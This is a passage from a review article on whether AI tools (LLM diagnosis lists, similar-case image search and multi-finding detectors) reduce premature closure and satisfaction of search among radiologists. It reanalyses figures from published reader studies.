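Every gain was statistically significant except that of Schramm's neuroradiologists. The readers who knew least gained the most, which is what we would expect if the lists supplied missing knowledge. These readers, the neurology and neurosurgery residents in Schramm's study, also wrote the least accurate and least complete descriptions. The LLMs did worst with those descriptions, so the readers who most needed alternatives received the poorest lists.

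Song's results probably overstate what an LLM alone can add. Claude and the readers received the same slide of selected images, but Claude also received a structured description that an experienced neuroradiologist had prepared from the full scan. Some of the apparent help from Claude may therefore have come from the neuroradiologist.

Neither study reports a comparison group that reread the scans without a list, so some of the gain may have come from the second reading rather than the list.

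### How often readers changed their minds

To find out whether lists help with premature closure, researchers would have to count how often readers switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, and how often they switched from the right one to a wrong one. None of the studies provides both numbers.

Spitzer's and Kim's teams did not record a diagnosis before the advice, so they cannot know which readers changed their diagnosis. Schramm's and Song's teams did, but the published results give only the overall gain. *The Expertise Paradox*, a preprint of Schramm's study, describes a statistical model of how each reader's result changed, so his team must have data that could show this.

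Song's percentages don't show how many correct diagnoses the trainees abandoned after seeing Claude's list. Across 381 readings, the three trainees' first choice was right in about 183 before they saw the list and about 224 afterwards. They could have gained those 41 by correcting 41 wrong diagnoses and abandoning no right ones, or by correcting 60 and abandoning 19. A hospital might accept the first result but worry about the 19 abandoned diagnoses in the second.

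After seeing Claude's list, the two neuroradiologists included the correct tumour among their three diagnoses about 24 more times over 254 readings, but made it their first choice only about five more times. They seem to have added Claude's suggestions below their own first choice. This may have been good judgment, since Claude's first choice was right in 50.4% of cases and theirs in 69.3%. Adding a diagnosis can still help the patient, for example if it prompts a test that finds the right tumour, but a reader can add one without seriously considering it.

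Readers responded differently to correct suggestions in two of Schramm's cases. In one, GPT-4.1 suggested the right diagnosis, a viral infection of the brain, to both a neurosurgery resident and a neuroradiologist, but only the resident benefited. In the other, the LLM correctly suggested a rare tumour to a neuroradiologist, who did not take it up.

All three brain MRI studies asked readers for up to three diagnoses even without AI. This is close to Busby and colleagues' advice against premature closure, so the unaided readers already had instructions that discouraged settling early, and any gain from the LLM came on top of that. The gains might be larger, or different, among radiologists who would normally give a single diagnosis.

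The timing of a list may also matter. Spitzer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which general practitioners diagnosed simulated patients. Suggestions made the doctors more accurate if they appeared before the doctors formed a first idea, but helped little afterwards. If the same is true of radiologists, a list that appears just before they sign the report may come too late to prevent premature closure. Readers in Schramm's and Song's studies did improve after committing to an answer, but mostly on measures that let them add a diagnosis without giving up their first one.

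A direct test would mix scans that suggest an obvious but wrong diagnosis with similar scans on which the obvious diagnosis is right. Radiologists would record one diagnosis for each scan. Half would then see a list of alternative diagnoses, while the other half looked at the scan again for the same amount of time. If the list reduced premature closure, the radiologists who saw it would abandon more wrong diagnoses than the other half, without also abandoning more right ones.

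## Does showing similar past cases correct a wrong diagnosis?

Similar-case search, also called content-based image retrieval, finds past cases that look like the scan. It works from the image, whereas an LLM's list of diagnoses depends on how well the reader describes the scan. In the published experiments, readers named the right disease more often with the search, by 2 to 55 percentage points. No team designed its experiment to test whether the search corrects a diagnosis the reader has already settled on, but the figures from one study imply that five residents changed 56 wrong answers to right ones and 18 right answers to wrong ones.

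### How the search works

Most of the experiments concern interstitial lung diseases, a family of more than 200 disorders that inflame or scar the lungs and often look alike on CT. Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *AI co-pilot*, describe how a Siemens Healthineers tool called Similar Patient Search handles such a scan:

1. The radiologist outlines an abnormal area on one CT slice.
2. A neural network on a remote server converts the outlined area into a list of numbers.
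3. The server compares this list with 13,658 stored ones. Each comes from an area that a chest radiologist marked as typical of a patient's disease, and together they cover 621 patients and 69 diseases.
4. The radiologist sees the eight diseases with the closest matches, along with sample images, and can open a textbook entry on each.

The developers train the network to give similar numbers to areas with the same abnormal pattern. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the network gave the outlined area (0.7, 0.2). Suppose also that the archive held a case of sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) at (0.6, 0.3), one of silicosis (scarring from silica dust) at (0.9, 0.1) and one of pulmonary fibrosis at (0.1, 0.9). The straight-line distances are √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22 and √(0.6² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.92, so the sarcoidosis case would appear first in the results. If the radiologist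 had outlined another part of the same lungs and the network had given it (0.2, 0.8), the pulmonary fibrosis case would have appeared first.

In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022) tested another system, which searches more than five billion small patches from 6,542 scans. Comparing an image with every patch would take too long, so an index groups similar patches, and the search takes less than a second. The system recognises 19 patterns, such as honeycombing, but its archive did not yet include the patients' diagnoses. It showed similar images and a list of diseases that can cause the pattern.

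Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues warn in their 2026 review, *Mind the gap*, that even the most similar case can mislead if nobody has confirmed its diagnosis, for example with a tissue sample. Confirmed cases can mislead too, because different diseases can look alike. *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT* tested a system whose five closest cases scored an average of 4.37 out of 5 for visual similarity. But when the patient's disease was not interstitial, only 64% of the retrieved cases were also non-interstitial.

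Results were similar for microscope slides of salivary gland tumours. In *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026), the best model's closest match had the right diagnosis in 62.5% of searches, and at least one of its top five matches did in 81.3%. In nearly one search in five, none of the five cases had the right diagnosis.

### How it could loosen a first diagnosis or strengthen it

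Similar cases could help an anchored radiologist because they show proven examples of diseases the radiologist had not considered. The radiologist can compare them with the current scan without having to remember what a rare disease looks like. The cases are ranked using only the image, so the radiologist's favoured diagnosis does not directly affect the ranking.

A wrong diagnosis can indirectly affect which past cases appear, because the radiologist chooses what to search for. For the toddler with leg pain, a radiologist who suspected cancer would probably have outlined the shinbone and left out the fragment beside the thighbone, the other sign of injury.

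Readers outline scans differently. Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists*, found that one resident outlined an average of 2.26 areas per patient, another outlined 1.06, and an expert always outlined one. The second resident usually drew large areas covering both the centre and the edge of the lung, while the other two readers often kept to the edge. The three could therefore get different past cases for the same patient.

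Readers using the Siemens tool can also filter the results by features such as "infectious" or "chronic", so a reader who already believes the disease is an infection can remove everything else. They can look up a disease by name and see images of it even if the search did not return it.

A reader may also notice only the cases that agree with the first diagnosis. A plausible wrong diagnosis is usually a disease that resembles the right one, so it will often be among the eight diseases on the screen. Seeing it there is weak evidence that it is correct, but an anchored reader might take it as confirmation.

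If the system searched the whole lung automatically, the radiologist would not choose the area. *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis* (Choe, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that does this by comparing how much of each abnormal pattern the lungs contain and where it lies. The radiologist could still dismiss retrieved cases that contradict their diagnosis.

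### Large gains over readers with no references

*Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues, 2021) reported the largest improvement. Three final-year medical students and three residents with at least three years' experience read 50 CT scans, then read them again two months later with the Siemens tool. The students' accuracy rose from 30.0% to 85.3% and the residents' from 60.7% to 93.3%.

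Several features of the design favoured the tool:

- The unaided reading always came first, so practice could explain some of the gain.
- The researchers picked cases from diseases that were in the tool's database, and chose representative scans.
- An answer counted as correct if any of up to three diagnoses was right.
- With the tool, readers could consult the textbook and filter the results using the patient's history. Without it, they had no reference source.

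The comparison is therefore like one between an open-book exam and a closed-book exam. The residents' accuracy in naming the main abnormal pattern also rose, but only from 76.0% to 85.3%. Most of their gain in diagnosis was probably knowledge of which diseases cause a pattern they had already recognised.

Haubold and colleagues tested a prototype of the same tool on five residents with 6 to 26 months' experience of chest CT. The residents read 50 scans of mostly rare diseases, then read them again with the tool at least three months later. They averaged 9.2 correct cases without the tool and 16.8 (33.6%) with it, again counting a case as correct if any of three diagnoses was right. Pogarell's residents reached 93.3% with the tool, but they were more experienced. They also had each patient's main symptoms and details such as smoking, while Haubold's residents knew only age and sex. This extra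 information may have contributed much of the accuracy that Pogarell and colleagues attribute to the tool.

Both teams recorded each reader's diagnosis without the tool, months before the reader searched with it. The gap kept readers from remembering the scans, but they had probably also forgotten their first diagnosis, so they had little to anchor on.

Haubold and colleagues came closest to avoiding this problem in an extra experiment a year later. Readers assessed the 50 scans without the tool and then again with it on the same day, and their scores rose significantly. But the readers had already seen the scans twice before the experiment, and no control group did the second reading without the tool, so a second look alone might have improved the scores.

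### Counting the diagnoses that changed

Haubold and colleagues acknowledge that similar-looking cases could lead a reader to abandon a correct diagnosis. They conclude that this had no major effect because no resident scored worse with the tool. But a resident who corrected ten wrong diagnoses and abandoned six correct ones would still score better.

Their published figures are enough to estimate the losses. For each resident, they report the number of correct cases in each round and a kappa score, which measures how far the two rounds agree beyond chance. Kappa is (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *o* is the observed share of agreement and *e* is the share expected by chance.

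Resident 2 was right in 10 of the 50 cases without the tool and 11 with it, and the kappa between the two rounds was 0.22. By chance alone, the rounds would be both right or both wrong in 66.8% of cases (0.20 × 0.22 + 0.80 × 0.78). A kappa of 0.22 therefore means that the result was the same in about 74% of cases, or 37 of the 50. For the score to rise by one, seven of the other 13 must have changed from wrong to right and six from right to wrong.

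The same calculation for all five gives this table:

| Resident | Right without the tool | Right with the tool | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 19 | 16 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 17 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 84 | 56 | 18 |

The calculation assumes that kappa measures agreement on whether a case was right or wrong. Haubold and colleagues do not state this explicitly, but it is probably correct, because these whole numbers reproduce all five published scores to two decimal places.

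The residents thus lost 18 of their 46 correct answers, or 39%. The tool may not have caused all of these losses. Because the residents knew so little about these diseases, some of their first answers were probably lucky guesses that they might not have repeated three months later. For the same reason, the tool can't be credited with all 56 corrections. A group that reread the scans without the tool would have shown how many answers change anyway.

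Choe and colleagues used a shorter gap of two weeks. Eight readers gave their most probable diagnosis for 80 lung scans, first without help and then with the three most similar cases. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%. AuntMinnie's *Image search engine boosts chest CT diagnostic accuracy* reproduces an example from the study, the scan of a 62-year-old man with nonspecific interstitial pneumonia. Four readers first chose another disease. All three retrieved cases had nonspecific interstitial pneumonia, and the four readers switched to that diagnosis in the second session. The other four had been right from the start, and three of them became more confident.

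This is the clearest published example of readers replacing a wrong diagnosis after seeing similar cases. But it is one case chosen as an illustration, and all the retrieved cases pointed to the same diagnosis. It also shows that agreement raises readers' confidence, which would do harm if the retrieved cases supported a reader's wrong diagnosis.

The readers didn't always accept the software's match. According to Böttcher and colleagues, it matched the patient's disease 80% of the time, but the readers scored only 60.9%. In at least about one reading in five, then, the software was probably right and the reader wrong. Anchoring could explain this, but so could reasonable doubt about an unfamiliar tool.

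### Smaller gains when readers keep their usual references

Radiologists normally look things up when they are unsure of a diagnosis, so a fairer comparison lets them do so whether or not they have the search system. Röhrich and colleagues ran such a comparison with four residents and four attending (fully qualified) radiologists. Each read 27 scans without the system and, 9 to 15 months later, 27 different scans with it. No one saw the same scan twice, so memory could not affect the result, but the readers had gained experience in the meantime.

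The abstract gives overall accuracy as 42.2% with the system and 34.7% without it, but those figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up. The difference across all readings was smaller.

| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist looked something up | 33 of 95 (34.7%) | 65 of 154 (42.2%) |
| Radiologist did not | 64 of 121 (52.9%) | 35 of 60 (58.3%) |
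| All readings | 97 of 216 (44.9%) | 100 of 214 (46.7%) |

Accuracy rose by more than five points in each of the first two rows but by less than two overall, because radiologists with the system looked things up much more often, and they were less accurate in the cases where they did. The bottom row is the fairer comparison, since the system itself changed how often they searched. The system more clearly improved speed, cutting reading time by 31.3% after adjustment. The study cannot show whether anyone revised a diagnosis, because each radiologist read each scan only once.

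Böttcher and colleagues also let readers use other sources throughout. Two residents read scans from 28 patients, divided into two sets of 14. In the main comparison, accuracy was 53.6% on one set with the Siemens tool and 35.7% on the other set without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the residents used the tool to reread the second set six weeks later, their accuracy on it rose from 35.7% to 46.4%.

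One resident accounted for all of that rise, going from five correct diagnoses to eight, while the other scored five both times. The published *p*-value of 0.375 fits only if the first resident corrected four wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one.

The residents' confidence did not rise as much when they had to use the tool as when it was optional. Böttcher and colleagues suggest that search results that conflicted with the reader's own diagnosis may have lowered confidence. Such doubt would be a first step towards abandoning an anchored diagnosis. However, the researchers did not record a diagnosis just before each search, so they can't show that the conflicts caused the doubt or that the doubt led to better answers.

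### Newer models, other organs and senior radiologists

*Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) is the best-designed of these comparisons. Its search tool uses DINOv2, an image model trained on unlabelled pictures, which the researchers trained further on medical scans. The radiologist opens an MRI slice that shows the abnormality, and the tool ranks 77 eye and orbital diseases by how similar their images are to that slice.

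The 36 participants were 16 residents, 10 board-certified radiologists and 10 senior radiologists. Each read four cases with the tool and four without, and half had the tool first. They could use Google and the reference site Radiopaedia throughout. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 73.6% when the tool was available (*p* = 0.049).

Senior radiologists seem to have gained even more, from 40.7% to 77.4%, but some of that gain probably comes from which readings were compared. The comparison groups readings by the references radiologists chose to use. Without the tool, radiologists used no references in 43 of 144 readings, usually because they recognised the disease at once, and they got about 80% of these right. The comparison excludes those readings, but it includes easy cases read with the tool, because radiologists who had the tool used it for almost every case.

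Accuracy was higher with the tool in 21 of the 48 cases, the same in 18 and lower in nine. In three of those nine, two of the three radiologists without the tool were right, but none of the three with it were. Different radiologists read each case with and without the tool, so it is unknown whether anyone abandoned a correct diagnosis. With only three readers in each group, some large differences will also occur by chance. Rumberger and colleagues state that they did not evaluate whether confusing cases misled readers. They suggest showing a confidence score beside each retrieved image and highlighting the regions that made it a match.

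Two other recent experiments found improvements in both accuracy and agreement between readers. Spada and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Park and colleagues in which nine readers classified 100 lung scans for one pattern of fibrosis, and both measures improved at different levels of experience. *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that four pathologists' average accuracy rose from 68.0% to 86.0% with a slide-search system, and their agreement rose from 0.33 to 0.63 on a version of kappa for several readers. Agreement is desirable when the retrieved cases are right, but if they are wrong, several readers may make the same mistake and a second opinion will be less likely to catch it.

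Few hospitals use such tools. Spada and colleagues write that no commercial system exists for radiology, but Pogarell's and Böttcher's teams describe the Siemens tool as commercially available.

Newer systems may give radiologists more control over what counts as similar. *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026) presents MedReCo, a model that takes an image and the name of a finding or disease, then ranks past cases by how closely they resemble the image in that respect. Its developers tested it on conditions that radiologists easily confuse, such as an enlarged pulmonary artery and swollen lymph nodes beside the artery.

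Searching past cases by diagnosis name could help a radiologist compare two rival diagnoses, but it could also encourage confirmation bias. A radiologist certain that the nodes are swollen could search only for swollen nodes and find several convincing examples. The software could reduce this risk by automatically showing the closest proven cases of the rival condition as well.

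## Do computer marks help readers who stop searching after the first finding?

Lists of diagnoses and similar past cases can only help with an abnormality that the reader has noticed, so they don't help with satisfaction of search, in which the reader finds one abnormality and overlooks another. In the most direct test of software that marks suspicious places on the image, marks that always pointed to one abnormality did not help radiologists find the others. Newer detectors look for many kinds of abnormality at once, and readers who use them often report more of the abnormalities present. No study appears to have tested whether these detectors reduce satisfaction of search.

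### The added nodule

Kim and Mansfield got their 22% figure for satisfaction of search by reviewing past errors. Experiments can measure the effect directly. In the 1990s Kevin Berbaum and colleagues, mostly at the University of Iowa, took chest radiographs that showed a real abnormality and made a copy of each with a simulated lung nodule added. Radiologists read both versions and rated their confidence in their findings. The researchers then compared how well the radiologists detected the original abnormality with and without the nodule, regardless of whether they found the nodule itself.

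Researchers chose nodules because they could simulate few other abnormalities realistically, according to a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. Psychologists call satisfaction of search “subsequent search misses” and study it by asking students to find Ts among Ls.

The copies have to be identical because the second abnormality a reader finds is usually the harder one. Comparing all second findings with all single findings would therefore show a loss even if finding the first did not affect the search for the second. Psychologists made this mistake for several years. When they analysed one set of data in four ways, the effect was significant each time, but its size ranged from 0.93 to 1.63 standard deviations.

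### Worse detection or a stricter threshold

A reader can miss more of the original abnormalities for two reasons. In the toy study from the first section, the abnormal scans scored 90, 80, 60 and 40, the normal ones scored 70, 50, 30 and 20, and the threshold was 60. If each scan also contained a nodule, the nodule might make the third abnormal scan look less suspicious and lower its score to 45. Or the scores might stay the same, but the reader might become more reluctant and report only scans that score at least 75.

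| | Abnormal scans found | False alarms | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the nodule | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| With the nodule: one abnormality looks less suspicious | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| With the nodule: stricter threshold | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.81 |

Both readers miss the same patient, but only the first has become worse at telling abnormal scans from normal ones, and the second has at least avoided a false alarm.

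The early Iowa studies, which used film, found that readers became less accurate at detecting other abnormalities when a nodule was added. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) repeated the experiment two decades later with computed radiography, which records the X-ray digitally. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the images also contained a test abnormality. The nodule did not significantly change the radiologists' accuracy on the test abnormalities (P = .93), but it made them more reluctant to report those abnormalities (P < .001). They spent about as long on the images with the nodule as without it.

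Berbaum and colleagues also reanalysed the early studies with modern statistics and found a shift in threshold there too, as well as the loss of accuracy. Readers' reluctance to report further findings was therefore probably present from the start, while the loss of accuracy had disappeared by 2015. They suggest changes in training and practice as a cause but say the reason is unclear.

A stricter threshold is not necessarily a bias. A radiologist who has found a possible cancer might reasonably leave out a doubtful scar that would deserve a mention on an otherwise clean film. The experiments do not show how often the unreported abnormalities mattered to the patient.

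### Why the next abnormality goes missing

The effect is named after its oldest explanation, from the 1960s, that radiologists are satisfied once they find something and stop looking. When Berbaum's team first tested this, readers spent as long on radiographs with two abnormalities as on those with one, which seemed to rule out the explanation. In an eye-tracking study, readers looked at the original abnormality for as long with a nodule present as without one. Another team found shorter readings when there were two abnormalities, but it had limited readers to 30 seconds, and they ran out of time on more than 80% of the images.

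Equal total times can hide a shorter search, however, as a 2013 experiment with chest CT showed. Because a CT scan has many slices, Berbaum and colleagues could compare the time readers spent on different parts of the scan. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained the added nodule and 12 seconds less on the others, but their total times did not differ significantly. Nobody can split the time this way on a single radiograph, so the early timing results are weaker evidence against early stopping than they first appeared. Most readers in the CT study were residents and fellows, and experienced radiologists might behave differently.

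A second explanation is depleted attention, in which the first finding uses up mental resources the reader needs for the next. Most of the support comes from the letter searches. People missed a second target more often when their eyes reached it within about half a second of the first, and less often when the researchers removed the first target as soon as it was found. A related idea is that finding one abnormality leads the reader to look for more of the same kind, which makes other kinds easier to miss.

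Eye-tracking results fit depleted attention better than early stopping as an explanation for missed abnormalities, at least on radiographs. In the study with the 30-second limit, readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, so stopping too soon does not explain most of those misses.

Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, tested the tuning idea by inserting simulated masses and calcifications into simulated breast images. Thirty-four people with experience of breast imaging and 42 students found 52.2% of lesions that appeared alone, but only 29.6% of the same lesions when they had already found another. Experience did not reduce this overall drop. Students found 36.7% of second lesions that were the same kind as the first and 18.9% of those that were a different kind, while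 the kind made no difference for experienced readers.

That last result deserves some caution. The experienced readers were no better than students at finding lesions, so the images may not have required much of their skill. They could not zoom or adjust the contrast, and only seven described themselves as mainly breast imagers.

### Ghosts in the forest

The best recent evidence for early stopping comes from *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles, which are cluttered roughly like dense breast tissue. A scene held an easy face, a hard face, both or neither. Each scene came in three versions that differed only in which faces were present. Participants clicked on each face they found, then on an X when finished, and had an average of 30 seconds per scene.

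Sixty people with no medical training found 58.3% of hard-to-find faces when they appeared alone and 48.1% when an easy one was in the same scene. Eighteen radiologists recruited at a congress in Vienna found 68.5% and 50.0%, respectively.

These comparisons include scenes in which participants clicked the hard face first. To isolate the effect of finding the easy face, the researchers also looked only at scenes where participants found it first or found nothing else. Leaving out the other scenes removes some of the hard faces that were easier to find, so the fair benchmark is lower than 58.3%. If *p* is the chance of finding the hard face when it is alone, and *q* is the share of double finds in which the easy face came first, the expected rate is *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.58 and *q* = 0.88, this is about 55%. Participants found 46.2% of the hard faces, so a loss of about nine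 percentage points remained. For the radiologists, the expected rate was 66.3% and the actual rate was 47.4%.

Participants also gave up sooner after finding an easy face. They searched for 12.8 seconds when they found the easy face but missed the hard one, compared with 16.5 seconds when they missed a lone hard face and so found nothing. People who usually kept looking for longer after an easy face found more of the hard ones (correlation 0.54) and had a smaller loss when both were present (−0.32). The second correlation is modest, accounting for about a tenth of the variation between people. These are also only correlations, and nobody was told to search for longer to test whether that helped. A programming error kept the researchers from repeating the analysis of individuals with the radiologists.

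Stopping earlier was also partly sensible in this experiment. A hard face appeared in one in three scenes that had an easy face, but in half of those that didn't, so participants who had found an easy face had less reason to keep looking than those who had found nothing. They may never have noticed this, since they got no feedback during the main session, but it is a reason not to attribute all the time saved to bias. The odds may be reversed in hospitals. For example, a patient with one fracture after a car crash is more likely than average to have another.

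### Missing what nobody was looking for

Inattentional blindness can cause similar misses even when there is no first finding. The best-known experiment put a gorilla in a lung scan, and Hults and colleagues also review one that used medically important findings. Fifty radiologists searched seven chest CT scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also contained a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. Because the scan contained two unexpected findings, satisfaction of search may also have contributed.

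Their review also contains a warning about computer marks, though it comes from surgery. Surgeons and trainees steered a camera through the nose of a model head, some with the outlines of arteries and nerves drawn over the picture. Those with the outlines steered more accurately, but only one of 15 noticed either a stray screw or a displaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of 17 who used the plain view. A later study, in which surgeons only watched a video, found no such effect, so the extra work of using the display may have caused the misses.

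People with better sustained attention miss fewer second targets, but tests of attention do not predict who will notice a truly unexpected object. Hults and colleagues therefore suggest another review by someone with different expectations. A detector could do some of this, since it checks every scan for the same list of abnormalities however the request is worded.

### Checklists and perfect marks

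Busby and colleagues recommend a checklist against satisfaction of search, and Gichoya and colleagues propose that software supply one. The Iowa researchers had tried checklists by 2006, and later had radiologists speak the checklist aloud. Neither method reduced the misses. (Adamo and colleagues write in their review that checklists "did affect" the error rates, but the surrounding passage makes sense only if they meant "did not".) But readers made fewer of these errors in an experiment that asked them to describe their search as they went. Contrast dye, which makes some abnormalities stand out, made the problem worse, perhaps because it drew attention away from everything else.

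Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) tested computer marks directly in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*. Sixteen observers read 57 chest radiographs, half of which showed various abnormalities, with and without an added nodule. The researchers simulated a detection program that always marked the nodule and nothing else, which is more accurate than any real program.

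Observers given the marks reported more nodules than readers in an earlier experiment without marks (49 compared with 43). But the ROC area for the other abnormalities still fell, from 0.68 without the nodule to 0.65 with it. This small loss was significant on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-tailed test, and it did not differ significantly from the loss in the earlier experiment (P = .52). Perfect nodule marks therefore do not eliminate satisfaction of search, but they may reduce it slightly, since a comparison of two separate experiments could easily miss a modest benefit.

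The observers also set a stricter threshold for reporting when they had the marks, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (P = .052). Berbaum and colleagues suggest that the observers may have searched less for the other abnormalities.

Why a mark on one finding does little for the next depends on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | Effect of marking only the nodule | Effect of marking everything |
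|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | None, or harmful: more readers find a nodule and have a reason to stop | Helps if readers check each mark before finishing |
| Depleted attention | Could help, by making the nodule easier to find | Could help, but every mark takes attention too |
| Search tuned to the first finding | None, or harmful: the mark strengthens the tuning | Helps by pointing to abnormalities of other kinds |
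| Stricter threshold | None | Helps only if a mark persuades the reader to report |

Only the depleted attention explanation predicts a benefit from marking the nodule alone, and the experiment did not detect one. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because a mark saves the effort of finding a nodule but not the effort of judging it. The other explanations predict no benefit. They also imply that the nodule program addressed the wrong finding, because it made the first finding more certain when the problem lay with the second.

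In the letter searches, when researchers later showed the same display without the first target, people found the remaining one about as often as if it had always been alone. Radiology software could imitate this by covering a nodule after the reader reports it and then showing the image again. Adamo and colleagues list such methods among those that still need research.

### Detectors that look for many findings

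In a 2023 study of a commercial program that detects several kinds of finding on chest x-rays, radiologists of all levels detected more abnormalities with it, and *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* puts the increase in sensitivity at 6 to 26%. Specificity did not fall, according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves x-ray reads for rads with varying experience*, which notes that some of the researchers were consultants to the manufacturer. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the patients had an average of 2.2 abnormalities each, more than in ordinary practice, so satisfaction of search had many chances to occur. But a higher total does not show whether the program helped readers find second abnormalities in particular or abnormalities of every kind.

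More recent studies disagree even about whether AI helps readers overall. At the Technical University of Munich, five radiologists read 1,861 chest radiographs once unaided and once with each of four commercial programs, looking for five kinds of abnormality. None of the programs consistently improved accuracy, and some led to more false alarms, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*. In a 2025 study, radiologists given a complete draft report by a generative model were faster and more sensitive to certain findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*.

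The gains were larger outside the chest. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, software covering eight abnormal findings raised readers' average sensitivity from 54.2% to 88.5% and their specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%. Because both rose, the improvement was not simply due to readers being more willing to report abnormalities. However, better accuracy alone does not show that satisfaction of search decreased.

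### Counting patients hides the second finding

A study that counts patients rather than individual findings can fail to detect satisfaction of search. If a patient has three fractures and the radiologist reports one, the study counts that patient as a success, and the two misses are recorded only if it counts fractures.

*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* reports detection rates by patient and by fracture. Radiologists who could choose whether to consult fracture-detection software read the images of 959 patients, 405 of whom had a total of 567 fractures. They identified 95.1% of the patients with a fracture but only 90.0% of the fractures. They therefore missed about 57 fractures, including every fracture in about 20 patients. Those patients account for at least 20 of the missed fractures, so up to 37, or about two-thirds, could have been in patients with another fracture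 that the radiologist reported.

The software detected all 57 fractures that the radiologists missed. The radiologists had its results available but either didn't look at them or didn't accept them. The software missed 37 fractures, all of which the radiologists found. None of the 567 fractures escaped both, which is hard to believe. Probably a fracture was counted only if one of the two had reported it, in which case the true sensitivity of both is lower.

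In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* (Giuliani, Masci and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists with less than a year's experience read 500 chest radiographs alone, and again three months later with software that detects ten kinds of finding. With the software, one radiologist's sensitivity rose from 80.6% to 99.7% and the other's from 82.9% to 99.0%. Specificity fell by about six percentage points for each.

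However, a senior radiologist reported 600 findings on the same images, while the two juniors reported only 449 and 502 with the software's help. The juniors therefore found at most 75% and 84% of what the senior radiologist reported. The published sensitivities must be based on something larger than single findings, probably radiographs, so a reader who reported one of three nodules would get full credit. The senior radiologist may have listed separately what the juniors grouped together. Still, a reader with a sensitivity of 99% could have missed many second findings. The senior radiologist had also used the software, so the comparison favours readers who agree with it.

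A study of children with brittle bones, who often have several fractures, shows a similar gap. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), AI raised radiologists' accuracy by 7.3 points when measured by examination, but by 3.7 points when measured by fracture. About two-thirds of the examination-level gain came from fewer false alarms. The software mostly helped radiologists recognize when a child had no fracture, and did less to help them find every fracture in children who had one.

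The 2026 protocol *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a trial whose primary outcome is whether the physician correctly identifies at least one of five findings. Finding one and missing four would count as a success, so the main result also won't show whether physicians miss further findings after the first. The secondary outcomes include the detection rate for each finding, which will be more informative.

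### What is still missing

Some researchers infer satisfaction of search, the tendency to stop looking after the first finding, from what AI finds afterwards. In *Unexpected early pulmonary thrombi in war injured patients* (2025), an algorithm detected blood clots in the lungs of injured patients, and radiologists had missed 60% of them. The researchers suggest that radiologists stopped looking after dealing with the injuries, but also that they did not expect clots so soon after an injury, which would be a different error. The study had no comparable patients with clots but no injuries, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

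Radiologists' own impressions of a model are no substitute for measuring what they miss. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists tested a model that writes a structured report on a CT scan. They strongly agreed that its reasoning contained correct observations (4.75 on average), but gave only 2.60 to the statement that it had found something they had initially missed, explaining that they had missed nothing. They would have given the same answer if both they and the model had overlooked a finding. Their reported time per scan also fell from about 26 minutes to 13. If part of that saving comes from searching less, the model could both save time and increase satisfaction of search.

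Eye tracking could test whether marks help readers who stop searching too early. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a 2025 preprint on a pilot with three readers, found that marks on chest radiographs changed how long readers took, how far their gaze travelled and how much of the lungs it covered. The main analysis included only images with correct marks, so it cannot show what readers do when the software marks one abnormality and misses another.

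Adding a detector that covers many findings to the old Iowa design would turn it into a two-by-two test, with and without the added nodule and with and without the detector. If the detector counteracts satisfaction of search, the added nodule should reduce readers' accuracy less when they have the detector. The test should include the detector's real mistakes, because these are likely to be most frequent on images with several findings. In a Danish study, commercial chest programs were less reliable on radiographs with four or more findings, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists deliver fewer false-positive results than advanced AI models*. A 2026 comparison on chest CT, *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, covered 353 nodules and masses in 102 patients. The two AI systems did worse when a patient had several nodules, whereas the radiologists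 had trouble with faint, hazy ones.

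## When does AI advice itself bias the radiologist?

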